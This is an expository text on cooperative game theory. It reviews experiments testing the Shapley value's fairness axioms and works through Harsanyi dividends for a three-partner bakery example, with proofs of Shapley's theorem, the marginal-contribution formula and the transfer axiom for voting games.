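Experiments can test whether people follow an axiom, though whether it is reasonable remains a matter for argument. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people at Brown University to divide money among three recipients. The participants saw the worth of every coalition and earned the same amount whatever they chose. They had to hand out the whole sum, so the experiment could not test efficiency. In all seven games, each recipient alone was worth nothing.

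De Clippel and Rozen told three stories about where the worths came from. In the first, the recipients earned imaginary objects by answering quiz questions, and objects from different people's baskets could form valuable sets, such as a left and a right shoe. In the second, the recipients got the same baskets by chance. In the third, the recipients were hypothetical musicians who could play as a duo or a trio, and all the amounts were ten times larger.

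Only about three people in ten followed the null-player axiom by giving zero to a player who added nothing. In one game the first two recipients were worth 60 together and the third added nothing. On average the decision makers gave the third recipient 11.34 dollars in the quiz version and 13.00 in the chance version. The musician who added nothing got 95 out of 600. The most common choice was an equal split in the quiz and chance versions, and a division between an equal split and the Shapley value with the musicians.

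The results largely supported symmetry. Average payments to interchangeable recipients did not differ significantly, and with one exception this remained true after de Clippel and Rozen excluded equal splits, which satisfy symmetry automatically. They had already dropped 12 of the 286 people for dividing the money unequally in a game where all three recipients were interchangeable, which biases the results slightly in favor of symmetry.

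Additivity held up surprisingly well on average. Two of the games differed only in that the grand coalition was worth 30 more in one, so by additivity and symmetry each recipient should have received 10 more. Eight of nine comparisons were consistent with this. In a second test, where one game was the average of two others, seven of nine comparisons were consistent with additivity. Individual divisions fit less closely. Apart from those who split both games equally, only 55 people passed the first test exactly, although anyone who rounds to a convenient number will fail a test of exact equality.

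For three-player games in which nobody can earn anything alone, de Clippel and Rozen prove that the only rules satisfying efficiency, symmetry and additivity are mixtures of the Shapley value and an equal split. Such a mixture fitted the average choices closely, with a weight on the Shapley value of about 37 per cent in both the quiz and chance versions and 61 per cent with the musicians. In one of the musicians' games, the duos could earn 800, 600 and 400 and the trio 900. The Shapley value is 400, 300 and 200, and people gave 374, 296 and 231 on average.

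The same mixture may not suit the bakery, because A and B can earn money alone there, and this seems to change how people think. d'Eon and Larson ran two online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after removing careless answers. The participants divided 60 pieces of gold among three characters in a video game, and this time the characters could be worth something alone.

Symmetry held again, in 87 per cent of the relevant divisions. Null players received zero in only 11 per cent. But additivity failed. Some games differed only in that every solo worth was 5 higher, with the pairs and the total unchanged. Under efficiency, symmetry and additivity, this should not change the division, because the extra 5s cancel out. In the bakery, for example, solo worths of 17, 11 and 5 would still give a division of 22, 10 and 4. Yet participants divided the total the same way in just 58 per cent of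 comparisons, and most of these matches came from people who always split equally.

The participants seem to have looked mainly at what each character could do alone. In one game A and B were each worth 15 alone and C nothing, but A gained much more from working with C than with B. The Shapley value gives them 30, 15 and 15. Most answers fell between an equal split and 30, 30 and 0, so participants treated B like A and often gave C less than B. People paid by the task may prefer a quick rule of thumb, and players of such games often share loot equally whatever anyone contributed. Still, the result makes me doubt that de Clippel and Rozen's mixture describes how people divide money in general. Their finding may depend on hiding the solo worths, which are the easiest numbers to use.

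### How people divide money between themselves

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022) tested the other reading of the value in *An experiment on the Nash program*, in which 176 students in Osaka bargained in groups of four for real money. Eighty students used Hart and Mas-Colell's offer procedure, in which a proposer drops out if anyone refuses the offer. The other 96 used Eyal Winter's procedure, in which players take turns announcing how much they demand for joining a coalition, and a coalition can form once its worth covers its members' demands. In theory, both procedures produce the Shapley value on average.

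Chessa and colleagues chose the four games with the axioms in mind. The first had two interchangeable players and the second had a null player. The third was the sum of the first two, and the fourth was double the first.

Efficiency often failed. The groups reached full cooperation in 62 per cent of cases with offers and 40 per cent with demands, counting a coalition of everyone but the null player as complete. Under the demand procedure, people often agreed on a smaller coalition before the fourth player had a turn.

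To compare the axioms, Chessa and colleagues started from each group's actual payments and changed them as little as possible to satisfy symmetry, then efficiency, then the null-player axiom. The squared size of each change measures how badly the group violated the corresponding axiom. They attributed the remaining distance from the Shapley value to additivity.

| Axiom | Offers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
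| Efficiency | 430 | 607 |
| Additivity | 271 | 321 |
| Symmetry | 38 | 85 |
| Null player | 64 | 7 |
| Total squared distance | 803 | 1,021 |

The figures for additivity are hard to interpret because both procedures favour whoever moves first and reach the Shapley value only as an average over different first movers. If A makes the first offer in the bakery and everyone plays perfectly, the payments are 30, 6 and 0. This method would count the entire difference between those payments and the Shapley value of 22, 10 and 4 as a failure of additivity, although no player has acted inconsistently.

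When all four players cooperated, average payments under the demand procedure did not differ significantly from the Shapley value in three of the four games. But in the combined game, all four cooperated in only 6 of 48 groups, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference. Offers led to more equal payments than the theory predicts, and proposals became even more equal after a refusal.

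Null players earned nothing on average when players made demands, as the axiom requires, but they earned something when players made offers. Chessa and colleagues suggest that proposers felt uncomfortable offering zero, but the motive may have been more selfish. An offer needs everyone's consent, so even a player who contributes nothing can block it, and a careful proposer might pay a little to prevent that.

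A later experiment supports the selfish explanation, since most groups did not pay the null player when they no longer needed that player's consent. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) let 344 other students make and revise offers or demands in any order for about five minutes. In the game with the null player, the other three formed a coalition without that player in 108 of 172 groups, and all four formed one in only 20.

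## Computing the Harsanyi dividends

The easiest way to calculate the three bakery partners' payments from the seven worths and four axioms is to find the Harsanyi dividend of each combination of partners first. The Shapley value then divides each dividend equally among the partners in that combination. Finding the dividends takes only addition and subtraction, and the results show which combinations the profit depends on.

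### Working up from the smallest coalitions

The dividend of a coalition T, written Δ(T), is the worth of T minus the dividends of all its smaller subcoalitions:

Δ(T) = v(T) − Σ Δ(S), summing over every coalition S that lies inside T and is smaller than T.

The empty coalition has a dividend of zero. A single player's dividend is therefore just the player's solo worth. Once the partners have the solo dividends they can work out the pairs, and then the full group:

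| Coalition | Worth | Dividends of smaller coalitions | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | none | 12 |
| B | 6 | none | 6 |
| C | 0 | none | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 12 + 6 | 12 |
| A and C | 24 | 12 + 0 | 12 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 + 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 36 | 12 + 6 + 0 + 12 + 12 + 0 | −6 |

The seven dividends add up to 36, the whole profit. The same thing works for any coalition. If we move the subtracted dividends to the other side of the definition, we get

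v(S) = Σ Δ(T), summing over every coalition T inside S, including S itself.

For A and C, for example, 12 + 0 + 12 = 24.

A's solo dividend is the 12 it makes selling bread at the bakery door. A's pair dividends with B and C are also 12 each, because selling the bread in the coffee shop adds 12 and so does delivering it. The pair dividend of B and C is 0 because coffee isn't suited to delivery.

### Why the last dividend is negative

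If the partners' earnings alone and the gains from each pair added up, the three together would make a profit of 42. They make only 36, because the coffee shop takes some of the delivery customers. The gain of A and B and the gain of A and C both include these customers, and the three-way dividend of −6 corrects for counting them twice.

Despite the −6, the partners are still better off together, because the three would make only 30 in total if B or C left. This dividend belongs to the whole group, and the calculation doesn't attribute the overlap to any one partner, so the −6 doesn't make C a burden.

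A negative dividend can be larger in absolute value than the amount to be divided. In the vote on a prize of 12 that any two of three people can take, each pair has a dividend of 12. The three pair dividends add up to 36, but the full group also gets only 12, so its dividend is 12 − 36 = −24.

When the worths are costs, negative dividends are common. For the two firms that share a building, the pair's dividend is 14 − (10 + 14) = −10, because both solo costs include the lift's price of 10 and the joint cost includes it only once. If the firms calculate with savings instead, the pair's dividend is +10. Switching from costs to savings always sets the solo dividends to zero and reverses the sign of all the others.

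### The alternating sum

A second formula goes straight from the worths to a dividend, without the smaller dividends in between:

Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summing over every coalition S inside T, including T itself.

Here |T| is the number of players in T. The worth of T has a plus sign, coalitions with one player fewer have a minus sign, coalitions with two fewer have a plus sign, and so on. In the bakery,

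Δ(ABC) = 36 − (30 + 24 + 6) + (12 + 6 + 0) = −6.

The solo worths are added because subtracting the worths of the pairs removes each solo dividend once too often. The worth of the full group includes each solo dividend once, but the worths of the three pairs together include it twice, since each partner belongs to two pairs. Adding the solo worth corrects for this. This is the inclusion-exclusion principle, which is also used to count the members of overlapping groups. Mathematicians call the general version Möbius inversion.

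The proof for coalitions of any size starts by replacing each worth in the formula with the sum of the dividends that make it up. A given dividend Δ(R) then appears once for every coalition S that contains R and lies inside T. If R is T itself, the only such coalition is T, which has a plus sign, so Δ(T) appears once.

If R is smaller than T, some player is in T but not in R. The coalitions between R and T form pairs that differ only in whether they include this player. The two members of each pair have opposite signs, so Δ(R) cancels out, and only Δ(T) remains. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) reaches the same result with the binomial theorem. If T has k more players than R, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k is zero.

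Every worth enters the formula with a coefficient of 1 or −1, so an error in one coalition's worth changes the dividend of every coalition containing it by the full size of the error. If A can make only 9 alone, not 12, A's solo dividend falls to 9, the dividends of the two pairs containing A each rise to 15, and the dividend of the full group falls to −9.

These errors accumulate in large groups. The dividend of a ten-player coalition depends on 1,023 worths. If each worth has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the dividend has a standard deviation of about 32. A single dividend of a large coalition is therefore unreliable when the worths are rough guesses. The Shapley value is much less sensitive to such errors. In the example above, A's payment changes only from 22 to 21.

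### Building a game from unanimity games

Write u_T for the unanimity game of T, worth 1 to any coalition that contains all of T and 0 to any other. We can write the whole bakery game as a sum of multiples of such games, with the dividends as the multipliers:

v = 12u_A + 6u_B + 12u_AB + 12u_AC − 6u_ABC.

The five dividends can be pictured as contracts. One pays 12 when A is present, another pays 6 when B is present, a third pays 12 when both are present, and the last charges 6 when all three players are present. A coalition settles every contract whose parties all belong to it, so A and B together collect 12 + 6 + 12 = 30.

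Each game can be written like this in only one way, because the solo worths fix the multipliers for single players, the pairs' worths then fix the multipliers for pairs, and so on up to the grand coalition. A game with n players has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, each with one worth and one dividend. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (2026) describes the conversion between the two lists as a linear isomorphism, meaning that it loses no information and that adding two games adds their dividends. The dividends are the game's coordinates, just as distances east and north are coordinates of a point on a map.

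A game can have far fewer nonzero dividends than worths. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players 1, 2 and 3 together produce two goods, and players 4 and 5 together produce one. The table has 31 worths, but only two dividends are nonzero, and the game can be written as 2u_123 + u_45.

### Players who add nothing, or nothing without someone else

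A player is null exactly when every coalition containing that player has a dividend of zero. To see why, suppose that player i joins a coalition S. The worth rises by the dividends of all the coalitions that i completes:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = Σ Δ(R ∪ {i}), summing over every coalition R inside S, including the empty one.

If all these dividends are zero, i adds nothing to any coalition. Conversely, suppose i adds nothing to any coalition. Taking S to be empty shows that i's solo dividend is zero. Taking S to be one other player then shows that the pair's dividend is also zero. Repeating this step for each larger size of S shows that the remaining dividends are zero.

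A dummy player can have a nonzero solo dividend, but every larger coalition containing the player has a dividend of zero. The watch repairer adds 10 to any group, so the repairer's solo dividend is 10 and every larger coalition containing the repairer has a dividend of zero.

A weaker condition also produces zero dividends. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, calls player i necessary for player j if j adds nothing to any coalition without i. Every coalition with j but not i then has a dividend of zero. In the bakery, A is necessary for C, whose van is useless without bread to deliver. This explains both zeros in the table, the one for C alone and the one for B and C together.

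In the factory with an owner and ten workers, no worker produces anything without the owner, and the workers don't affect each other's output. Only ten of the 2,047 dividends are nonzero, one for each pair of the owner and a worker, and each is 1.

### Positive games

A game is positive if none of its dividends is negative. In a positive game, an extra player never lowers a coalition's worth. A player's marginal contribution also never falls as the coalition grows, a property called convexity. Both follow from the formula for marginal contributions above, because no term in the sum is negative and a larger S only adds terms.

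The bakery game is neither positive nor convex, since C adds 12 when joining A but only 6 when joining A and B. A game can be convex without being positive. Suppose three people make nothing alone, 1 in any pair and 2 all together. The first person to join adds 0 and the next two add 1 each, so contributions never fall as the group grows, but the dividend of the full group is 2 − 3 = −1.

Dehez lists games about queues, rivers and legal liability among the positive games. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) studies product games, in which the players' effects multiply. These games are positive if every player's effect is an increase. Suppose that three engineers can raise a factory's output of 100 by 50, 20 and 10 per cent. The first two together raise it to 180, so they are worth 80, which is 10 more than the sum of their solo worths,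 50 and 20. This extra 10 is the pair's dividend, and it equals 100 × 0.5 × 0.2. The dividend of all three is 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. Every dividend is a product of this kind, so a game with n players needs only n percentages rather than 2ⁿ − 1 separate worths.

Dehez points out that any game is the difference between two positive games, one made from its positive dividends and the other from its negative dividends with their signs reversed. For the bakery, the second game is 6u_ABC. A linear rule's payments in positive games therefore determine its payments in every other game.

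### From coefficients to dividends

Dehez credits Shapley with showing in 1953 that every game is a unique combination of unanimity games, and the dividends appear as the coefficients in that proof. Harsanyi introduced them under the name "dividends" in 1959. In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), he developed the idea further and applied it to payoffs that players cannot transfer freely.

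The name comes from Harsanyi's account of how people bargain. According to *The grand dividends value* (Besner, 2022), Harsanyi assumed that each player belongs at once to every "syndicate" that includes that player, and that each syndicate pays its members a dividend on top of what they receive from other syndicates. In a three-player game, A would belong to four syndicates: A alone, A and B, A and C, and all three players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, by contrast, assumed that each player belongs to only one coalition.

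Besner doubts that the Harsanyi dividend suits things that people can use many times over, such as patents. In Besner's example, companies 1, 2 and 3 are worth 0, 1 and 4 alone. Companies 1 and 2 are worth 2 together, 1 and 3 are worth 6, 2 and 3 are worth 9, and all three are worth 18. The Harsanyi dividend of the full group is 6. But Besner supposes that the three pairs make different products and can all operate at once, which would bring in 2 + 6 + 9 = 17. The full group then adds only 1, which Besner calls its grand dividend.

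If company 3 formed the two partnerships separately and split the gains equally, it would make 5 with company 1 and 6 with company 2, or 11 in total. Its Shapley value in the three-company game is only 9, so Besner concludes that it would refuse to join on those terms.

This is a good reason for company 3 to object, but we can't tell from the seven worths whether a company can be in two partnerships at once. The bakery could have the same worths as a group of patent holders, but A cannot sell the same loaf in the coffee shop and from the van, so adding up the full profits of the pairs would make no sense for the bakery. We need to know which kind of business the table describes before we interpret a dividend as the gain from cooperation.

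### Handling one player at a time

The recursive definition becomes slow as the number of players, n, grows, because the calculation for each coalition includes all its subcoalitions. *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) gives a figure of about 3ⁿ steps for the straightforward method. The base is 3 because, for a coalition T and a subcoalition S, each player can be in S, in T but not S, or outside T.

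A faster method handles one player at a time. Start with the list of worths. For the first player, take every coalition that contains the player and subtract the number currently listed for the same coalition without the player. Then do the same for the second player, using the updated list, and continue until every player has had a turn. In the bakery:

| Coalition | Worth | After A | After B | After C |
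|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| A and C | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| B and C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 36 | 30 | 6 | −6 |

In the bottom row, the 30 in the third column is A's marginal contribution to B and C. A adds 24 to C alone, so B's presence raises A's contribution by 6, the next number in the row. Without C, B's presence would raise A's contribution by 12. C therefore lowers the increase by 6, which gives the last number, −6. The final column is the same whatever order the players are taken in.

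Each player belongs to half of all the coalitions, counting the empty one, so each turn takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ subtractions and the whole procedure takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. For three players, this procedure and the recursive definition both take 12 subtractions. For 20 players, the procedure takes 10,485,760, compared with about 3.5 billion for the recursive definition.

The method is much older than its use in game theory. *Fast Möbius and Zeta Transforms* (2022) traces it to factorial designs, experiments that test several treatments in every combination. Computer scientists often call it Yates's algorithm, after the statistician Frank Yates. *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (Kennes and Smets, 2013), which dates from around 1990, presented fast versions for the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. In that theory, Möbius inversion separates the evidence for a set of possibilities as a whole from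 the evidence that supports a smaller part of it.

Even the fast method needs every worth as an input, and with 30 players there are more than a billion of them.

### When most dividends are zero

Computing the dividends takes less work if most are known to be zero. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) calls a game d-additive if every coalition with more than d members has a dividend of zero. If 20 players affect each other only in pairs, the 20 solo worths and 190 pair worths determine the worths of the other 1,048,365 coalitions. But the assumption has to be right, and in the bakery example, assuming only pairwise effects would overstate the profit by 6.

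Aleandri, Ciardiello and Di Liddo (2025), in *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions*, give an example with ten technology firms: three in the car sector, three in semiconductors and four in telecommunications. A coalition's worth depends on how many licences its members can grant to firms in other sectors, at α each, and how many sublicences those firms could pass on, at β each. The worth is calculated separately for each sector and the results are added, so any coalition with members from different sectors has a dividend of zero. Only 29 of the 1,023 coalitions lie within one sector, and 19 of those have nonzero dividends.

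The sign of a dividend can mislead, as the three car makers show. All three are connected to the same partner outside their sector, which could pass on their technology to two more firms, also outside the sector. Each car maker's solo worth includes 2β for these two sublicences, for a total of 6β across all three, although together they can reach those firms only once. Each of the three pairs of car makers therefore has a dividend of −2β, which brings the total to zero. The dividend of all three is +2β, which adds back the value of the two sublicences, counted once.

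Czarnecki and colleagues describe a dividend as the surplus that a coalition creates, which works well for pairs. For coalitions of three or more, a dividend may only offset corrections made by the dividends of coalitions with one fewer player. For example, the three car makers create nothing new as a group of three, but their dividend is still positive.

Aleandri and colleagues also note that the dividends become harder to calculate as more firms share partners, and they use another method to find the Shapley value for networks in general.

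### Checking the arithmetic

Dividends computed with the recursive definition can be wrong and still add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Suppose the partners write 18 instead of 12 as the dividend of A and B. The recursion then gives −12 for the full group, and the total is still 36. The error appears only when they check the coalition of A and B, whose dividends now add up to 36 instead of its worth of 30. It is therefore worth checking every coalition, or at least recalculating the last dividend with the alternating sum.

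The partners can reverse the fast method by replacing each subtraction with an addition. This should turn the dividends back into the worths.

Some mistakes are common enough to recognise from their results. For the full group in the bakery, where the right answer is −6, they give:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtracting only the solo worths | 18 |
| Subtracting only the worths of the pairs | −24 |
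| Subtracting the worths of all smaller coalitions instead of their dividends | −42 |
| Choosing each sign by the size of S instead of the difference in size between T and S | 6 |

The last mistake is easy to miss because it gives the right answer for every coalition with an even number of players. A quick test is to calculate A's solo dividend, which this mistake would make −12.

Another error is to set the empty coalition's worth to zero when it isn't zero. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) allows the empty coalition to have a worth of its own and subtracts it from each solo worth. If the bakery partners do this with the 5 in rent from the tenant upstairs, all seven dividends stay the same. But if they leave the rent out of the empty coalition's worth and keep it in all the others, each solo dividend is 5 too high, each pair's is 5 too low, and the full group's is 5 too high. The dividend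 of B and C becomes −5, although a coffee shop and an idle van don't reduce each other's profits.

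## Why the axioms give equal shares of every dividend

By Shapley's theorem, only one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity, and it splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. We can prove this by writing the game as a sum of multiples of unanimity games, which are simple enough for the axioms to determine the payments, and then adding those payments.

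### Dividing one dividend at a time

One piece of the bakery game is 12u_AC, which pays 12 to any coalition containing both A and C. B makes no difference to this piece, so by the null-player axiom B gets nothing from it. A and C are interchangeable, because neither achieves anything without the other, so by symmetry they get the same amount. By efficiency the payments add up to 12, so A and C get 6 each.

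The argument works for the dividend of any coalition T:

1. A player outside T never changes the worth of a coalition in the game Δ(T)u_T. By the null-player axiom, that player gets 0.
2. Take two members of T and a coalition that contains neither. If one of them joins, the coalition is still worth 0, because the other is missing. By symmetry, all members of T get the same payment.
3. The grand coalition contains T and is worth Δ(T). By efficiency, the payments add up to Δ(T), so each member gets Δ(T)/|T|.
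4. The whole game is the sum of these pieces. By linearity, a player's payment in the whole game is the sum of his or her payments in the pieces.

The result is

φᵢ(v) = Σ Δ(T)/|T|, summing over every coalition T that contains i.

In the bakery, five of the seven dividends are nonzero:

| Coalition | Dividend | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
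| A and C | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, B and C | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 10 | 4 |

The columns also show how much each player's payment depends on each of the others. If B left, A would lose the 6 from their joint dividend but would no longer have 2 deducted for the overlap, so A's payment would fall by 4, to 18.

*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) uses the same shares to measure the importance of a group. It removes the group's members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has just before being removed. If A leaves the bakery first, A adds 22 and B, left with only C, adds 6. If B leaves first, B adds 10 and A adds 18. The total is 28 either way, because each coalition that includes at least one member of the group contributes one member's share of its dividend. Adding A's and B's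 payments gives 32, because that sum includes both players' shares of each dividend they have in common.

### Checking that the rule satisfies the axioms

So far the proof shows only that no other rule can satisfy all four axioms. The equal-dividend rule might also fail one of them, in which case no rule would satisfy all four. No rule does when the thing to be divided comes in whole units. Czarnecki and colleagues consider two players who jointly create one indivisible item, such as a parliamentary seat. Efficiency requires that one of them get it, but symmetry requires that both or neither get it.

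With divisible money the four axioms are compatible, and the dividends make this easy to check.

Efficiency holds because the |T| members of a coalition T each receive Δ(T)/|T|, which together make up the whole dividend, and all the dividends add up to v(N). The null-player axiom holds because every coalition containing a null player has a dividend of zero. Linearity holds because adding two games, or multiplying a game by a number, does the same to the dividends and so to the shares.

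Dividing every dividend equally satisfies symmetry. Suppose that i and j are interchangeable, and let R be any coalition that contains neither. The alternating sums for Δ(R ∪ {i}) and Δ(R ∪ {j}) have the same terms, except that j replaces i in the second. This doesn't change the worth of any coalition in the sum, so the two dividends are equal. Each coalition that includes i but not j therefore has a counterpart of the same size and dividend that includes j but not i. The two players also get equal shares from every coalition that includes both, so their totals are equal.

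### From dividends to marginal contributions

Most textbooks give the Shapley value as a weighted sum of marginal contributions, without mentioning dividends. We can get this formula by substituting the alternating sum for each dividend.

First pair the coalitions in the alternating sum, so that each one containing player i stands next to the same coalition without i. The two have opposite signs, so each pair becomes a marginal contribution:

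Δ(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) [v(S) − v(S without i)], summing over every coalition S inside T that contains i.

For A and the full group, this is 12 − 24 − 24 + 30 = −6.

Now collect everything that multiplies one marginal contribution. A's contribution of 12 to the empty coalition enters four dividends: those of A, of A and B, of A and C, and of all three. The signs alternate with the size of the coalition, and A's shares of the dividends are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. The weight on the 12 is therefore

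1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

A's contribution of 24 to B enters only two dividends, that of A and B and that of all three players, so its weight is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. A's contribution of 24 to C has the same weight. A's contribution of 30 to B and C together enters only the dividend of all three players, so its weight is 1/3. A therefore gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 22.

For n players, consider player i's contribution to a coalition that has s members once i has joined. It enters the dividend of every coalition that we can form by adding k of the n − s outsiders. Writing C(n − s, k) for the number of ways to choose them, the weight is

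Σ (−1)^k C(n − s, k) / (s + k), for k from 0 to n − s.

This sum equals (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n and 0! is 1. One proof replaces each fraction 1/(s + k) with the integral of x^(s + k − 1) from 0 to 1. By the binomial theorem, the terms combine into the integral of x^(s − 1)(1 − x)^(n − s) from 0 to 1, a standard integral called the Beta function, which has the required value. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* derives Shapley's formula from the unanimity games with the same tools. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (2018) proves the special case s = 1, in which the weight is 1/n.

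Repeated subtraction gives the weights without integrals. For three players, the first line is 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Subtracting each number from the one before it gives a second line, 1/2 and 1/6, and doing this again gives a third, 1/3. The last numbers in the three lines are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, which are the weights for coalitions of three, two and one. The method works because each extra player outside the coalition replaces the alternating sum with the difference between two neighbouring sums.

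The complete formula is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)], summing over every coalition S that contains i, where s is the size of S.

Many texts let S stand for the coalition before i joins, so they write the same weight as s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Readers can easily go wrong by taking the weight from one text and the coalition sizes from another.

The integral also has a reading of its own, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen found in 1972. Suppose that B and C each turn up for work with probability t, independently of each other. A's expected contribution is

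12 + 12t + 12t − 6t².

A always collects the solo dividend, collects each pair dividend with probability t, and collects the full group's dividend only if both other players come. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 12 + 6 + 6 − 2 = 22. A's share of a coalition's dividend is thus the average probability that all the other members come, which is 1/|T| for a coalition T with |T| members.

### When cooperation never hurts

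The proof assumed that the axioms hold for every game, including −6u_ABC, in which three people who are worth nothing apart lose 6 by coming together. Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games. The game −6u_ABC isn't superadditive, so the axioms in that theorem place no condition on it.

The solution is to move the negative dividend to the other side of the equation:

v + 6u_ABC = 12u_A + 6u_B + 12u_AB + 12u_AC.

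Every game in this equation is superadditive. On the right, A gets 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. On the left, A gets the unknown payment plus 2, so the unknown payment is 22. The same subtraction gives 12 − 2 = 10 for B and 6 − 2 = 4 for C. This method works for any superadditive game because every game is the difference between two positive games, and positive games are superadditive.

The choice of class affects how strong the efficiency axiom must be. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* start from a weaker condition, that the payments never exceed v(N), and derive efficiency from it. Suppose a rule paid out only 30 of the bakery's 36. Reversing the sign of every worth gives a game in which the partners together lose 36. Adding this game to the original gives a game in which nobody contributes anything, and everybody gets zero. By additivity, the partners' payments in the reversed game must cancel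 their original ones, so they add up to −30. This is more than the −36 available, which breaks the weaker condition.

This argument depends on the reversed game, so it fails if only superadditive games are allowed. In those games, paying each player their solo worth never exceeds the total. This rule is also additive and symmetric and satisfies the dummy axiom, but it can leave money undivided. It pays the partners 12, 6 and 0, which leaves 18. For superadditive games, efficiency therefore has to be assumed in full.

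### Voting games

Linearity is more problematic in voting games, where a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing coalition 0. Adding a member never turns a win into a loss, and the grand coalition wins. The Shapley value of such a game is the Shapley-Shubik index, which Shapley and Shubik proposed in 1954 as a measure of voting power.

If we add two voting games, the grand coalition is worth 2, so the sum is not a voting game. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) notes more generally that linear combinations of voting games are almost never voting games. A rule that covers only voting games satisfies additivity automatically, since it never applies to the sum of two games.

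The other three axioms leave a lot open. Suppose that a motion passes if A and at least one of B and C vote for it. At least three rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom on all voting games:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value, scaled to add up to 1 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Equal split among players who are not null | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

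Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, proved that Shapley's axioms do not single out one rule for these games, and restored uniqueness by changing one axiom. The replacement is now called the transfer axiom. It combines two voting games v and w in ways that always produce another voting game. A coalition wins in v ∨ w if it wins in at least one of the two games, and it wins in v ∧ w if it wins in both. The axiom is

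φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

Every coalition's worths in v ∨ w and v ∧ w have the same sum as its worths in v and w, so any additive rule on the class of all games also satisfies the transfer axiom.

In the example, let v be the game in which A and B must both agree, and w the game in which A and C must. A coalition wins in v ∨ w if it contains A and at least one of the others, which is the rule for passing the motion. It wins in v ∧ w only if it contains all three. The first three axioms fix the payments in v, w and v ∧ w, because these are unanimity games. A therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each.

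The same method works for every voting game, and Abe (2026) writes out the general proof in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*. A voting game is the ∨ of the unanimity games of its smallest winning coalitions, those that lose if any member leaves. Applying the transfer axiom repeatedly turns the game's payments into an alternating sum of payments in unanimity games. For a majority vote among three people, the unanimity games of the pairs AB, AC and BC enter with a plus sign. Any two of these pairs together include all three people, so each of the three overlaps between pairs is the unanimity game of ABC and enters with a minus sign. The overlap of all three pairs is the same game and enters with a plus sign. Each player therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 3/3 + 1/3 = 1/3.

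The transfer axiom is hard to judge as stated because few people have an opinion about ∨ and ∧. Abe reports an equivalent version from 2005 that is easier to judge: if the same losing coalitions become winning in two different games, every player's power changes by the same amount in both. For example, if all three players must agree and the rules change so that A and B can also win without C, then A and B each gain 1/6 and C loses 1/3. The same rule change has the same effect if A and C could already win without B. Someone might reasonably object that a new way of winning is worth less to A when A already has another.

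In this example the two members of the new winning coalition gain equally. Malawski (2002), in *Equity properties of the Shapley value as a power index*, requires that whenever a single losing coalition becomes winning, all its members gain the same amount of power and all outsiders lose the same amount. The Shapley-Shubik index is the only index that meets this condition.

Abe shows that it is enough to assume the transfer axiom for games in which nobody has a veto, if we also assume that each player's power is the same whether we measure it by winning or by blocking. In the example, A can block the motion alone, and B and C can block it together. If we treat the blocking coalitions as the winning ones, A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before.

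Dubey also found that Shapley's original axioms are enough if the class includes every game whose worths are all 0 or 1, even games where adding a member can turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Some sums of games then stay within the class. For example, the game in which A and C must both agree is the sum of a game that only the pair AC wins and a game that only the full group wins. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* (1995) applies Dubey's idea to the class of all games with transferable utility and shows that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms when additivity is weakened.

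### Using only the game in question

To settle on the Shapley value for their own business, the three partners don't need to accept the axioms for every game that three people could play. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game even if they hold only on the additive group generated by its subgames. A subgame describes what the members of one coalition can do when everyone else adds nothing. The additive group contains every game made by adding and subtracting these subgames any number of times.

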